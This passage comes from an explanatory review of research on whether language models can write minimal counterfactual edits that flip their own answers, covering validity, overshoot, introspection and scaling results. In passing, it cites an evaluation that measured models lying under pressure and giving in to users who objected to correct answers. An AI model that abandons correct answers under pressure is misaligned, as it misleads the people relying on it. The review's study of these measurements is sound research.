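| House prices | unconstrained | 95.6% | 0.363 | 0.04% |
| House prices | minimal | 19.6% | 0.026 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | unconstrained | 97.9% | 0.357 | 0.09% |
| Heart disease | minimal | 27.1% | 0.021 | 14.4% |

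Under the unconstrained prompt, almost every edit worked, but on the house price and heart disease tables the valid edits overshot the smallest valid edit by more than a third of the table's span on average. Under the minimal prompt, the valid edits overshot by only about 2%, but most edits failed. Validity on the income table fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. Across all three tables, exact match rose from 2.9% to 14.9%.

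In round numbers, 100 unconstrained requests produced 97 edits that worked, of which 3 were as small as possible. The same number of requests for the smallest change produced 28 edits that worked, of which 15 were as small as possible. Asking for the smallest change is therefore five times as likely to produce the exact boundary, but it usually produces a false statement instead, and the reader cannot tell from the reply which one they have.

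No model managed both on any table. The best exact match anywhere was 31.5%, from Gemma 2 27B on income.

### Where the edits land

When Mayne and colleagues used the unconstrained prompt to ask o3 for a house that it would price above $1,500,000, o3 proposed the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. On the heart disease data, it chose the highest or lowest values in 34% of its edits.

Such edits work because each feature in these two tables mostly shifts the answer in one direction. More bedrooms, bathrooms and space all point to a higher price, so if any house in the table gets the answer "above", the largest one almost certainly does. But an edit that is the same for every small house gives the user no information about the particular house they asked about. The owner of a house that only just missed the threshold and the owner of a tiny one would both read that they needed 10,000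 square feet and four bathrooms.

The income table has no such corner, since the model may not predict that a 96-year-old with a doctorate earns the most. On this table, the models often chose values from certain regions. For example, when the target was an income above $50,000, Llama 3.3 70B often chose an age between 30 and 50 and a bachelor's degree. This may partly explain why the overshoot was smaller on income, since a move towards the middle of a table is usually shorter than a move to a corner. Mayne and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the income table has only two features.

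Their introductory illustration shows both tendencies. The original row describes a 65-year-old whose education ended at sixth grade. When asked for an edit without constraints, the model changed the age to 35 and the education to a bachelor's degree, at a distance of 0.45. When asked for a minimal edit, it changed the age to 55 and left the education unchanged, at a distance of 0.06.

The first reply describes a typical person with a good income and has little to do with the person in the question. The second makes a small change to the original person, of the kind that usually failed. Under the minimal prompt, the models' edits tended to stop short of the boundary and succeeded mainly when the original row was already close to it.

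### Changing the distance, the wording and the temperature

Mayne and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment to see whether the pattern came from their choices. First, using Llama 3.3 70B, they replaced Gower's distance with three other measures. The $L_1$ measure divides each difference by that feature's typical spread and adds up the results. The $L_2$ measure does something similar with squared differences. The semantic measure uses a separate model to turn the English descriptions into vectors that represent their meaning, then compares the vectors.

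| Distance | Validity, unconstrained | Validity, minimal | Excess, unconstrained | Excess, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gower | 100% | 15.21% | 0.1393 | 0.0305 |
| $L_1$ | 100% | 12.66% | 0.1403 | 0.0169 |
| $L_2$ | 100% | 11.87% | 0.1026 | 0.0001 |
| Semantic | 100% | 11.88% | 0.5845 | 0.1280 |

Each excess distance is a fraction of the largest distance in the table under the same measure, so comparisons down a column mean little. For instance, squaring shrinks small differences to almost nothing, which helps explain the $L_2$ figure of 0.0001. In every row, however, validity and excess distance both fall sharply when the prompt asks for a minimal edit.

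Mayne and colleagues describe this check as an experiment on house prices, but all four numbers in the Gower row match their full results for Llama 3.3 70B on income. The corresponding house-price figures are 100%, 10.31%, 0.4092 and 0.0099. The error remains in the version they published at a conference in November 2025.

Either someone copied the wrong row, or the whole check used the income table. The second explanation seems more likely, because 243 valid edits out of 1,920 give a validity of 12.66%, and no whole number of edits out of 1,600 rounds to that figure. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers may have left out a few unusable replies, which would change the denominator. If the check did use the income table, where the models overshot least, then the choice of distance makes little difference on that table, and its effect on house prices is unknown.

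For the second check, o3 wrote twenty versions of each prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B answered them on the house-price table. Llama's behaviour varied only slightly across versions, and no version produced edits that were both valid and minimal. But the rewordings were fairly conservative. The researchers told o3 to keep the full list of allowed values when rewording the unconstrained prompt, so every version of that prompt included the largest possible house. The check therefore cannot show whether the models would have chosen the extremes as often without that list.

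The third check raised the temperature from 0 to 1. For the six models other than o3, average validity rose from 25.5% to 25.8% under the minimal prompt and fell from 96.3% to 94.9% under the unconstrained prompt. Some individual results changed more, such as Gemma's validity on income under the minimal prompt, which fell from 50% to 37%. The gap between the prompts remained wide for every model.

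### What a small excess distance means

On house prices, o3's mean excess distance fell from 0.419 under the unconstrained prompt to 0.015, or 1.5% of the table's span, under the minimal one. These averages include only valid edits, which were all of o3's edits under the unconstrained prompt but only 40% under the minimal one. The lower average therefore doesn't show that o3 can reliably locate its boundary that closely when asked.

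That 40% is not a random sample, because a small edit works only if the original row is already near the boundary, and there it cannot overshoot by much. In the worked example, the edit to 3,500 sq ft was invalid, so it would not count towards the average. The same edit to a house that needed only 500 more square feet would count as a perfect success. A model that makes small edits everywhere, even where larger ones are needed, can therefore have a very low mean excess distance.

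Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out invalid edits, and that readers might want to know how far these fall short. A shortfall could be defined in the same way as the excess. For example, the edit to 3,500 sq ft stops 1,500 sq ft too early, so it would have a shortfall of 0.039. Researchers could also compare the two prompts on the same rows by computing the unconstrained overshoot only where the minimal edit worked.

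Exact match doesn't have this problem because it counts every row. Dividing it by validity gives the share of valid edits that were minimal. For o3 on house prices under the minimal prompt, 23.9% of all edits were exact matches and 40.3% were valid, so about 59% of the valid edits were minimal. Across all models and tables, this share is about 54% under the minimal prompt and 3% under the unconstrained one.

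A rule that ignores the boundary can do even better than this, so the result may not show that the models can sometimes locate the boundary. The rule always changes the area by one step of 500 sq ft, up if the target is "above" and down if it is "below". No smaller edit exists in the house table, so every valid edit the rule makes is minimal and has an excess distance of zero.

There are 80 combinations of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, each with 20 possible areas. If the model's answer switches at most once as the area grows, at most two of the 20 houses in each combination are directly beside the switch. The rule's validity and exact match are therefore at most 10%.

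Under the minimal prompt, six of the seven models scored between 7.3% and 13.2% on exact match for house prices. This is close to what this rule could achieve, so their scores are weak evidence that they can locate the boundary. The rule could not reach o3's 23.9%, so o3 must have done something better at least some of the time.

### Whether the trade-off is forced

Mayne and colleagues call their result a trade-off between validity and minimality, but the two goals are compatible. If the target answer occurs anywhere in the table, some row with that answer is closest to the original, and proposing that row gives an edit that is both valid and minimal. A writer who knew the model's answers would therefore score 100% on validity and exact match, with no excess distance.

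A trade-off does arise for a writer who doesn't know where the boundary is. Suppose for simplicity that only the area may change and that the answer always switches between 5,000 and 5,500 sq ft, halfway along the list. Each house then needs between one and ten steps to cross the boundary, with each number equally common. A writer who changes every house by the same number of steps in the right direction would get these results.

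| Change in area | Validity | Mean excess distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sq ft | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 2,500 sq ft | 50% | 0.026 | 10% |
| 5,000 sq ft | 100% | 0.059 | 10% |

Larger changes make more edits work, but the ones that work overshoot further. Exact match stays at 10% because each amount of change is exactly right for one house in ten. Improving all three columns at once would require information about the boundary.

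The real models' unconstrained edits to houses overshot by 0.363 on average, about six times as much as the change of 5,000 sq ft that always works in the simplified case. The comparison is rough because the real boundary depends on all four features, but it suggests that the need for a safety margin doesn't explain most of the overshoot. A model that names the largest house in the table is giving an example of an expensive house rather than choosing a cautious margin.

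The overshoot makes the edit uninformative, but it is not strictly a mistake, because the unconstrained prompt did not ask for a small change. The models did make a mistake under the minimal prompt, because they were clearly told to cross the boundary and mostly did not.

If a model placed each edit at its best guess of the boundary, and its guesses were too far as often as too near, about half of its edits would work. Under the minimal prompt, validity averaged 28%, and it exceeded 50% in only two of the 21 combinations of model and table, both on income.

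Part of this shortfall could come from the task itself. To find the smallest edit, a model has to reject every smaller one, and wrongly accepting even one gives an edit that doesn't work. The worked example has three smaller enlargements, to 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500 sq ft. If the model judged each correctly with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would wrongly accept at least one of them 27% of the time. With ten smaller candidates, the figure rises to 65%. A model that predicts its own answers fairly well could therefore still choose an edit too small to change its answer. Further experiments by Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models fail because of poor self-prediction more than unstable answers or bad arithmetic.

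The two prompts therefore seem to produce different errors for the same reason, which is that neither kind of edit depends much on where the boundary lies. The experiment only used prompts that asked either for any change or for the smallest one. A request for a modest change with some room to spare might have given results in between.

A related trade-off remains even when the decision boundary is known. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) studies advice to people who have received an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. People rarely follow such advice exactly. Someone who needs a raise of $500 may get $505, or $499.95. If the advice leads to a point exactly on the boundary, a small deviation is as likely as not to leave the person with the unfavourable decision.

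For a simple linear classifier, and deviations that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula of Pawelczyk and colleagues amounts to

$$P(\text{the edit fails}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, the distance by which the advice goes past the boundary, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no margin, the advice fails half of the time. For a 10% risk of failure, the margin must be about $1.28\sigma$.

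In the example of the clinician's patient, the invented boundary is 125 mmHg. If his readings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 8, he would have to aim for about 115 to be rated "low risk" on nine days out of ten. A target of 110 is then more sensible advice than 125, although its excess distance is 15 points. A good reply would give both numbers and identify 125 as the boundary. Day-to-day variation cannot justify the overshoot in the tables, however, because the lookup applies every edit exactly as the model wrote it.

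### How far small tables speak for ordinary text

Mayne and colleagues expect models that fail on inputs with two to four features to struggle more with richer inputs, where the smallest valid edit is harder to find. This expectation is reasonable for minimality, but the evidence from free text is more mixed for validity.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal changes, and the largest model in each of their two families, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, still usually changed its answer. Llama did so for 82% of film reviews and 87% of sentence pairs, and Qwen for 94% of both. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures are also validity rates, and they are far above the 28% that Mayne and colleagues found with their minimal prompt.

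The two groups prompted models differently. Kalyvas and colleagues defined a counterfactual as a minimal edit "with the words or phrases crucial for classification changed", which encourages the model to reverse everything that affects the classification. Mayne and colleagues asked for an edit that only just crosses the decision boundary. A model could satisfy the first request by turning each complaint in a review into praise, as in the example about the dull movie, without being able to predict how much praise would have been enough.

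The materials also differ. A model can learn from ordinary language which words make a review positive, but not whether a particular model's price estimate passes $1,500,000 at 4,500 or 5,000 square feet. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" may also move a review far past the boundary between negative and positive in a single word, with no intermediate step to get wrong. Edits to free text could therefore have high validity and still overshoot the boundary by a large amount, which nobody has measured. The closeness scores of the two largest models, between 0.77 and 0.88, don't show whether this happens, because the smallest valid edit of each text is unknown.

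Results on census records show that the unconstrained prompt doesn't always produce large edits that work. On the two-feature income table, under that prompt, 100% of Llama 3.3 70B's edits worked, and 89% of the edits by the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation did. On the fuller records that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used for the same income question, only 67% of Llama 70B's edits and 34% of the R1 distillation's worked.

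The valid edits to the fuller records were also small, changing around a tenth of the text. When a model can edit only age and education, it can hardly avoid changing something important, whereas a longer record has many details that may not affect the answer. The two studies also differ in other ways, including their prompts and reply formats, so the number of features may not be the whole explanation.

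The tables contain every combination of values, including a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, and a 17-year-old with a doctorate. These rows count as much as ordinary ones, although few users would ask about them. A model's answers to them may follow no sensible pattern, which would make its boundary harder to predict. Mayne and colleagues do not report results for realistic rows alone. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

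For free text, researchers can at least put a lower limit on how much larger an edit is than necessary. They can undo part of a valid edit, resubmit the text, and check whether the answer is still the target. The edit that kept the words "to engage the audience" made three replacements, so there are only six partial versions to test. If the model still classifies any of them as positive, the full edit was larger than necessary. If not, that edit needed all three replacements to work, though a different change of one or two words might still have been enough.

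## Why models misjudge the size of the edit needed

When Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest edit that would change their answer, about seven in ten of the proposed edits did not change it. To do better, a model must give answers stable enough to have a boundary between them, tell which of two edits is smaller, and correctly predict its own answer to the edited input. Mayne and colleagues examined each requirement separately and regard all three as necessary but not sufficient.

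### A boundary that stays in place

If small changes in wording shifted a model's answers, an edit could fail because the boundary had moved, even if the model had judged it correctly. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the question for the income table, varying the opening, the structure and the order of the two options. Llama 3.3 70B answered them at temperature 1, which adds randomness that the main experiment avoided.

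The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had failed in the main experiment, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions. All of Llama's unconstrained edits to this table had worked, so the failures came from the minimal prompt, under which 15.2% of edits were valid. Counting the failed edits that worked under at least one version as valid would raise that figure only to about 22.5%.

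The check covers one model and the simplest of the three tables, and the boundaries in the four-feature tables may be less stable. A stable boundary can also be hard to predict. If a model always put a 43-year-old with a certain degree above $50,000 but 42- and 44-year-olds with the same degree below it, rewording the question would not reveal the irregularity.

### Telling which edit is smaller

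To test the second requirement, Mayne and colleagues gave each model a house from the house-price table and asked which of four others, picked at random, was nearest to it by Gower's distance. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, the three reasoning models chose correctly in 98.65% to 100% of cases, and the other four models in 58% to 72%.

Weak arithmetic may therefore hold back the second group, but it does not explain the failures of the first. The 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation picked the nearest house 98.65% of the time, yet only 12.8% of its minimal edits to houses worked. GPT-4.1 picked correctly 72% of the time, and 19.3% of its edits worked. Errors in measuring distance also would not explain invalid edits, because a model that could predict its own answers but measured badly would choose an edit that worked but was larger than necessary.

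The test is easier than the real task in that four random houses usually lie at clearly different distances, whereas finding the smallest edit involves near ties, such as adding a bedroom versus adding a bathroom. Mayne and colleagues therefore read some of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, which the model writes before it answers, and found the distances correct in every trace they checked. In a trace they print from a later experiment, the model fails to divide by the number of features, so every distance is four times too large, but the order of the candidates stays the same.

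### Forecasting its own answer

Mayne and colleagues read 30 randomly selected R1 70B traces from the house-price table and found none in which the model considered what its own answer would be. The model often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system whose answers it could not check.

In one trace, the original house has 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors, and the model had priced it above $1,500,000. The model was then asked to revise the house so that "your answer" would fall below that price. It reasoned that larger homes cost more, rejected 500 square feet as possibly "too extreme", and settled on 2,000. It also removed two bathrooms and a floor. The edit covers 0.41 of the table's span, and the model's reasoning is entirely about what makes houses expensive.

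If one trace in ten contained a forecast, a sample of 30 would include none only about 4% of the time, so written forecasts are probably rare for this model on this table. Unwritten forecasts could still be common, because a trace may leave out much of the computation behind an answer.

In a follow-up experiment, Mayne and colleagues told the model to make forecasts. They added a six-step plan to the minimal prompt:

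1. Propose a revised house.
2. Imagine seeing that house in a new context, and predict your answer.
3. Check whether the predicted answer differs from the original one.
4. If it does, move the candidate closer to the original house. If not, move it further away.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until you have evaluated at least five different houses.
6. Submit the closest house that passed the check.

The prompt also described this as a self-modelling task and included a warning that an independent instance of the model would judge the result. The plan would be a reasonable way to search for the boundary if the forecasts were accurate. R1 70B now wrote forecasts, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and mean excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. Mayne and colleagues noticed that the forecasts were often wrong but did not count how often.

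One printed trace suggests how the plan can break down. The original house is close to the largest in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. The model calculated the distance for four small reductions and picked the smallest, a cut to 9,500 square feet. It then predicted, "based on my internal model", that this house would fall below $1,500,000. It made no prediction for the other three, so it chose the edit by distance alone and used the prediction only to confirm that choice. The trace may not be typical, since Mayne and colleagues say that the model generally followed the steps well. It also doesn't show whether the edit worked, because the final answer printed beneath it is a quite different house, identical to the one in the earlier trace and probably copied from there by mistake.

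A forecast made in the middle of a conversation can also be wrong because the earlier turns are still in the model's context. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that these turns can change a model's answer to an edited input even when the model is actually answering it rather than forecasting its answer. So even a model that silently classified each candidate house could mispredict its answer in a new session.

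### Three accounts of the failure

Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models have no self-model because nothing in training rewards one. Pretraining rewards knowledge of the outside world. Later training rewards good answers, but not correct predictions of what the model would say in a separate session. On this account, a model should forecast its own answers no better than a well-informed outsider would, and instructions to forecast should help little. The result of the six-step plan fits this account. Training on forecasts should help more, but the evidence is divided on whether it gives a model an advantage over outsiders. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports an advantage, while Karvonen and colleagues found none.

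A second account is that models draw on general knowledge to write their edits. Madsen and colleagues pointed out that a good imitator of people could write working edits without any self-model. Such edits should work where people largely agree, as they do about film reviews, and fail where the answer depends on a threshold peculiar to one model. General knowledge that bigger houses cost more is enough for a model to propose the biggest house in the table. That knowledge may even include the usual price of a 5,000-square-foot house. But the boundary lies where the model's own price estimates cross $1,500,000, and those estimates can be wrong. If this account is right, asking about "a human" instead of "you" should also make little difference, as Madsen and colleagues found with Llama 2.

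These two accounts are compatible. The first says what is missing, and the second says what the model relies on instead.

The third possibility is that the models misread the task as a question about some other classifier. The 30 traces suggest this. But if misreading were the main obstacle, validity should have risen sharply when the prompt insisted that the model was predicting itself, and it rose by only two percentage points. The ordinary minimal prompt had already mentioned "your internal decision boundary". The misreading may have persisted even with the six-step plan, since R1 70B mostly kept making general remarks about prices. The experiment therefore weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

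None of the three directly explains why minimal edits are too small more often than too large. One plausible reason is that a model can calculate distance, because the minimal prompt gives the formula, but the prompt gives nothing comparable for predicting the model's own answer. A model that ranks candidates by distance and accepts the first one that sounds plausible will tend to choose too small an edit, as R1 70B may have done with the cut to 9,500 square feet. Researchers could test this by collecting forecasts for a list of houses before revealing the distance rule.

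### Do untrained models predict themselves better than others do?

The first two accounts both imply that a model has no special advantage in predicting itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gives the usual standard for such an advantage, which is that a model with access to its own state should report on it better than a different model with the same outside information. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the objection that similarity complicates this comparison, because models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. To address this, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a nearly identical model as the comparison. They found no evidence that a model's stated judgements about language predict the probabilities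 it assigns to sentences beyond what the nearly identical model would predict.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the forecast most like the one needed for an edit by asking models whether a specific change to the prompt would change their answer. Two Qwen models first answered questions that contained a hint, which was either a user's opinion on whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly or a suggested answer to an exam question, such as one from a professor. Each model then saw its own response and said whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers determined whether the hint changed the answer by sampling ten responses with it and ten without, and they balanced the cases so that guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model from another company, answered the same question about the Qwen models from the transcript alone. The accuracies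 below are calculated from the published rates of correct and false "yes" answers.

| Model and questions | Model about itself | Opus 4.8 about that model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, online disputes | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, exam questions | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, online disputes | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, exam questions | 59.0% | 79.5% |

When asked whether a change would alter its answer, the smaller Qwen model almost always said "yes" and the larger one almost never did. In a search for the smallest edit, a model that expects every change to alter its answer would accept the smallest candidate, while one that expects no change to matter would keep going to the edge of the table. The table experiments included neither Qwen model, so the parallel is only suggestive. The comparison also does not separate access from ability, because Opus is the stronger model. A model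 that nearly always gives the same reply may still have some information that its yes-or-no answers don't reveal.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report the broadest negative result in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. For giving in to users, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct exam answer when the user objected, separately for each school or university subject. The table shows the average correlation between the measured rates and forecasts, where 1 means the forecasts tracked the differences perfectly and 0 means they did not track them at all.

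| Forecast | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model about itself | description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model about itself | its own measured record | 0.19 |
| Outside model about it | the same record | 0.28 |
| Model about itself | the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model about "capable AI agents in general" | the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models, each about itself | the exact test questions | 0.35 |

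Information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself did not. The last row somewhat overstates how well the other models forecast, because averaging several forecasts removes noise that a single forecast keeps. In a fairer comparison, which checks the same forecasts against every model's behaviour, a model's forecasts correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

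This happened even though some behavior was specific to individual models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that model-specific differences made up about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam performance and about 97% in tests where models act as agents under a policy, with other tests falling in between. They conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave. Madsen and colleagues give a similar account, but with people instead of assistants.

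The result applies only partly to counterfactual edits. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates over many questions, and a model does not compute a rate when it answers a single question. Proposing an edit requires the model to predict its answer to one input, which it could in principle do by answering that input.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of this narrower kind and got a positive result. They gave the models no extra training and did not let them reason in writing. In one task, a model had to name the word that would appear at a given position in its own answer to a writing prompt. In another, it had to forecast the probabilities it would give to two actions in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, and the researchers compared this forecast with the average of ten reasoned answers. They used only the 196 of 750 dilemmas on which a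 panel of three models disagreed strongly, so that a model could not succeed by naming the obvious choice. Two further tasks asked models to recognise which wording of a prompt had produced their response, and to guess a word from clues they had written themselves.

Overall, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021). But this result pools all four tasks, only two of which are forecasts, and the comparison does not adjust for each model's similarity to itself. Forecasting the first word of an answer is also very close to starting the answer. Naphade and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2's forecasts for the dilemmas were closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. More cautious probabilities could explain part of that improvement, because their measure heavily penalises confident errors.

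The strongest evidence for an advantage comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, of which Mayne was also a lead author. It covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar inputs, including heart disease and income records that differ in at most two features. A model classified one record and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to the other record, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

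$$NSG = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. To isolate self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Scores fell in all five families. The smallest drop was 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 (from 35.0% to 33.2%) and the largest was 4.3 for GPT-5 (from 35.9% to 31.7%), with both drops calculated before rounding. Reasoning traces that only the original model had seen may account for some of this, but the Gemma models write no such traces, and their scores also fell.

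The effect is consistent but small. By these figures, an outsider's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own. The experiment also measures how useful an explanation is to a reader, and an explanation could identify the features that matter to a model without locating the point where its answer switches. In a clinical setting, for example, an explanation might correctly identify blood pressure as a major factor in the model's ratings but put the boundary at 110 when it is at 125.

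Even a clear advantage would not prove that a model represents itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that a model may predict itself well by running the same computation it would use to answer, without representing its own states. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so success did not require access to that activity.

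For counterfactual edits, running the same computation would be enough, because a user only needs the forecast to be right. That makes the failure on the tables more puzzling, since the model can answer the question about each candidate house in a few words. Mayne and colleagues' records show how all seven models classified every row, so researchers could also test whether o3's edits work more often on o3's own decision boundary than on GPT-4.1's. If the edits rest on general knowledge alone, o3 should have little or no advantage on its own boundary once researchers adjust for how far the two boundaries lie from the original rows.

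## The effect of model size and reasoning

If edits fail because models predict their own answers badly, larger models and models that reason in writing before replying might do better. Increasing the size of very small models clearly helps, but above about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the effect of size depends on the task. Reasoning has helped less than one might expect.

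### Ten models from 1 to 72 billion parameters

Kalyvas and colleagues made the most systematic comparison by size. They tested four Llama 3 and six Qwen 2.5 models and compared sizes only within each family, because models from different families also differ in design and training. The film reviews and the sentence pairs (from the e-SNLI dataset) each had two possible answers. The results here are for their basic prompt, which names the target answer and asks for minimal changes.

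| Model | Flip rate, reviews | Closeness, reviews | Flip rate, sentence pairs | Closeness, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 0.50 | 22% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 0.75 | 21% | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 0.70 | 65% | 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 0.88 | 87% | 0.78 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 0.61 | 53% | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 0.80 | 55% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 0.73 | 80% | 0.79 |
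| Qwen 14B | 81% | 0.81 | 84% | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 0.74 | 95% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 0.78 | 94% | 0.77 |

Across all combinations of model, task and prompt, model size and flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate. In a regression that controlled for task, model family and prompt, flip rate rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). Kalyvas and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive because the same models and texts recur in many of the combinations.

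The average of 12 points combines a steep rise among smaller models with a much flatter one among larger models. On the reviews, Llama gained 77 points between 1B and 8B, which is three doublings, but under 3 points between 8B and 70B, which is slightly more than three. On the sentence pairs, the gains fell less sharply, from 42 points to 22. A second regression fits this pattern better. In it, each doubling in size doubles the odds of a flip, so a model at 50% would go to 67%, then 80%, then 89%.

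Llama 1B changed about half of the text of the reviews, yet its answer changed only 3% of the time. This low flip rate could come from poor classification or poor edits, since a model that classifies almost every review as positive would rarely change its answer however good its edits were. Kalyvas and colleagues do not report how accurately each model classified the original reviews. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the 1B model's edits to the 70B model. If the larger model gave the target answer, the smaller model's poor classification would explain the low flip rate.

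Model size had a correlation of only 0.32 with closeness and 0.16 with similarity of meaning, but both figures pool tasks with different trends. For Llama, similarity of meaning rose from 0.61 at 1B to 0.97 at 70B on the reviews, but fell from 0.78 to 0.74 on the sentence pairs. A review keeps its subject when a few judgements change, whereas to alter whether one sentence follows from another, a model often has to change who is involved or what they are doing, as when "An animal is running outside" becomes "A cat is running outside".

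### Overlap with the words that people marked

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether models edit the words that people consider decisive. In both datasets, annotators had marked the passages that support the correct answer. The measure, evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP), is the share of a model's changes that fall inside those passages:

$$ESMP = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of replacements, insertions and deletions inside the marked passages, and $FP$ is the number outside them. In the earlier example, the movie was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". If annotators had marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage", the seven-word edit would make five changes inside the marks and two outside, where it deletes "the audience", so it would score 5/7, or 0.71. The three-word edit would score 1.

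The measure excludes marked words that the model did not change. Kalyvas and colleagues chose this because a score for covering all the evidence would reward larger edits.

ESMP rose with model size almost as consistently as the flip rate did, with a correlation of 0.78. On the reviews, averaged over the prompts, it rose from 0.33 for the smallest Llama to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 to 0.59 for Qwen. The best single result was 0.61, so about four in ten changes still fell outside the marked passages. Random edits would score roughly the share of the text that annotators marked. The paper does not give that share, so it is hard to say how far above chance the small models were.

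Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. Their measure, ESMP, supports only the weaker claim that larger models edit the words a person would edit. If a model's answer depended on a film's title, an edit to the title would accurately explain the answer but score zero. Larger models may therefore score higher simply because they know more about how people read reviews.

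### How the prompt changed the edits

The same study compared three prompts. With the basic prompt, the model writes the edit in a new session. With the second, it writes the edit in the conversation where it gave its first answer. With the third, it first lists the words that caused its answer and then changes only a minimal set of those words. The averages below, calculated from the published results, cover all ten models and both tasks.

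| Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness | ESMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Same conversation | 65% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Decisive words first | 63% | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Listing the words first gave the closest edits in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the highest ESMP also in 15. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it also lowered the flip rate, and they warn that such edits can look better to a reader while describing the model less accurately. The drop is clear against the same-conversation prompt, which had the higher flip rate in 13 combinations. But compared with the basic prompt, listing the words first raised the flip rate in 11 combinations and lowered it in 9.

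The effect of the two-step prompt depended largely on model size. Among models of up to 8 billion parameters, the flip rate was higher than with the basic prompt in 9 of 12 comparisons. Among larger models, it was lower in 6 of 8, all six involving Qwen models. The largest fall was for Qwen 72B on reviews, from 94% to 83%. Perhaps small models benefit from doing the task in two steps, while large ones can already identify what to change, and keeping to a list rules out useful edits. In the similar experiment by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, Llama 70B's flip rate on yes-or-no decisions about people fell from 90% to 47%, which fits this explanation. But in the study of ten models, the two-step prompt raised Llama 70B's flip rate on reviews from 82% to 89%.

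### Three pairs of models on six tasks

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, larger models usually do better than smaller ones, although they write that smaller models do better. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six tasks, which gives 18 comparisons. With the unconstrained prompt at temperature 0, the larger model had higher validity in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 5, with one tie. When the model had to name the decisive parts first, the larger model had higher validity in 13 and the smaller in 5.

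The sentence may have "smaller" and "larger" the wrong way round, because it makes an exception for MGNLI, the three-way task on sentence pairs, where Gemma 9B beat Gemma 27B by 91% to 23%. In the abstract of the later conference version, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues list model size among the factors they varied but draw no conclusion about it.

The 12 to 5 count overstates how general the advantage is, because half of the larger models' wins come from Llama. The next table gives average validity over the six tasks. Its last column shows the gain each pair would have made at 12 points per doubling.

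| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Larger wins, loses, ties | Gain | Gain at 12 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and 70B | 35% | 73% | 6, 0, 0 | 38 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B and 24B | 64% | 67% | 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Gemma 9B and 27B | 52% | 65% | 4, 2, 0 | 12 | 19 |

Llama gained almost exactly what the regression predicts, and Mistral gained almost nothing. The larger Gemma model won on four tasks, but three of those wins are doubtful because the 9B model produced an edit in fewer than one in five cases. Without those three, the smaller model wins by 5 to 3 across Mistral and Gemma. Users therefore cannot safely assume that the larger of two models in the same family will explain its answers better.

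### Reduced numerical precision

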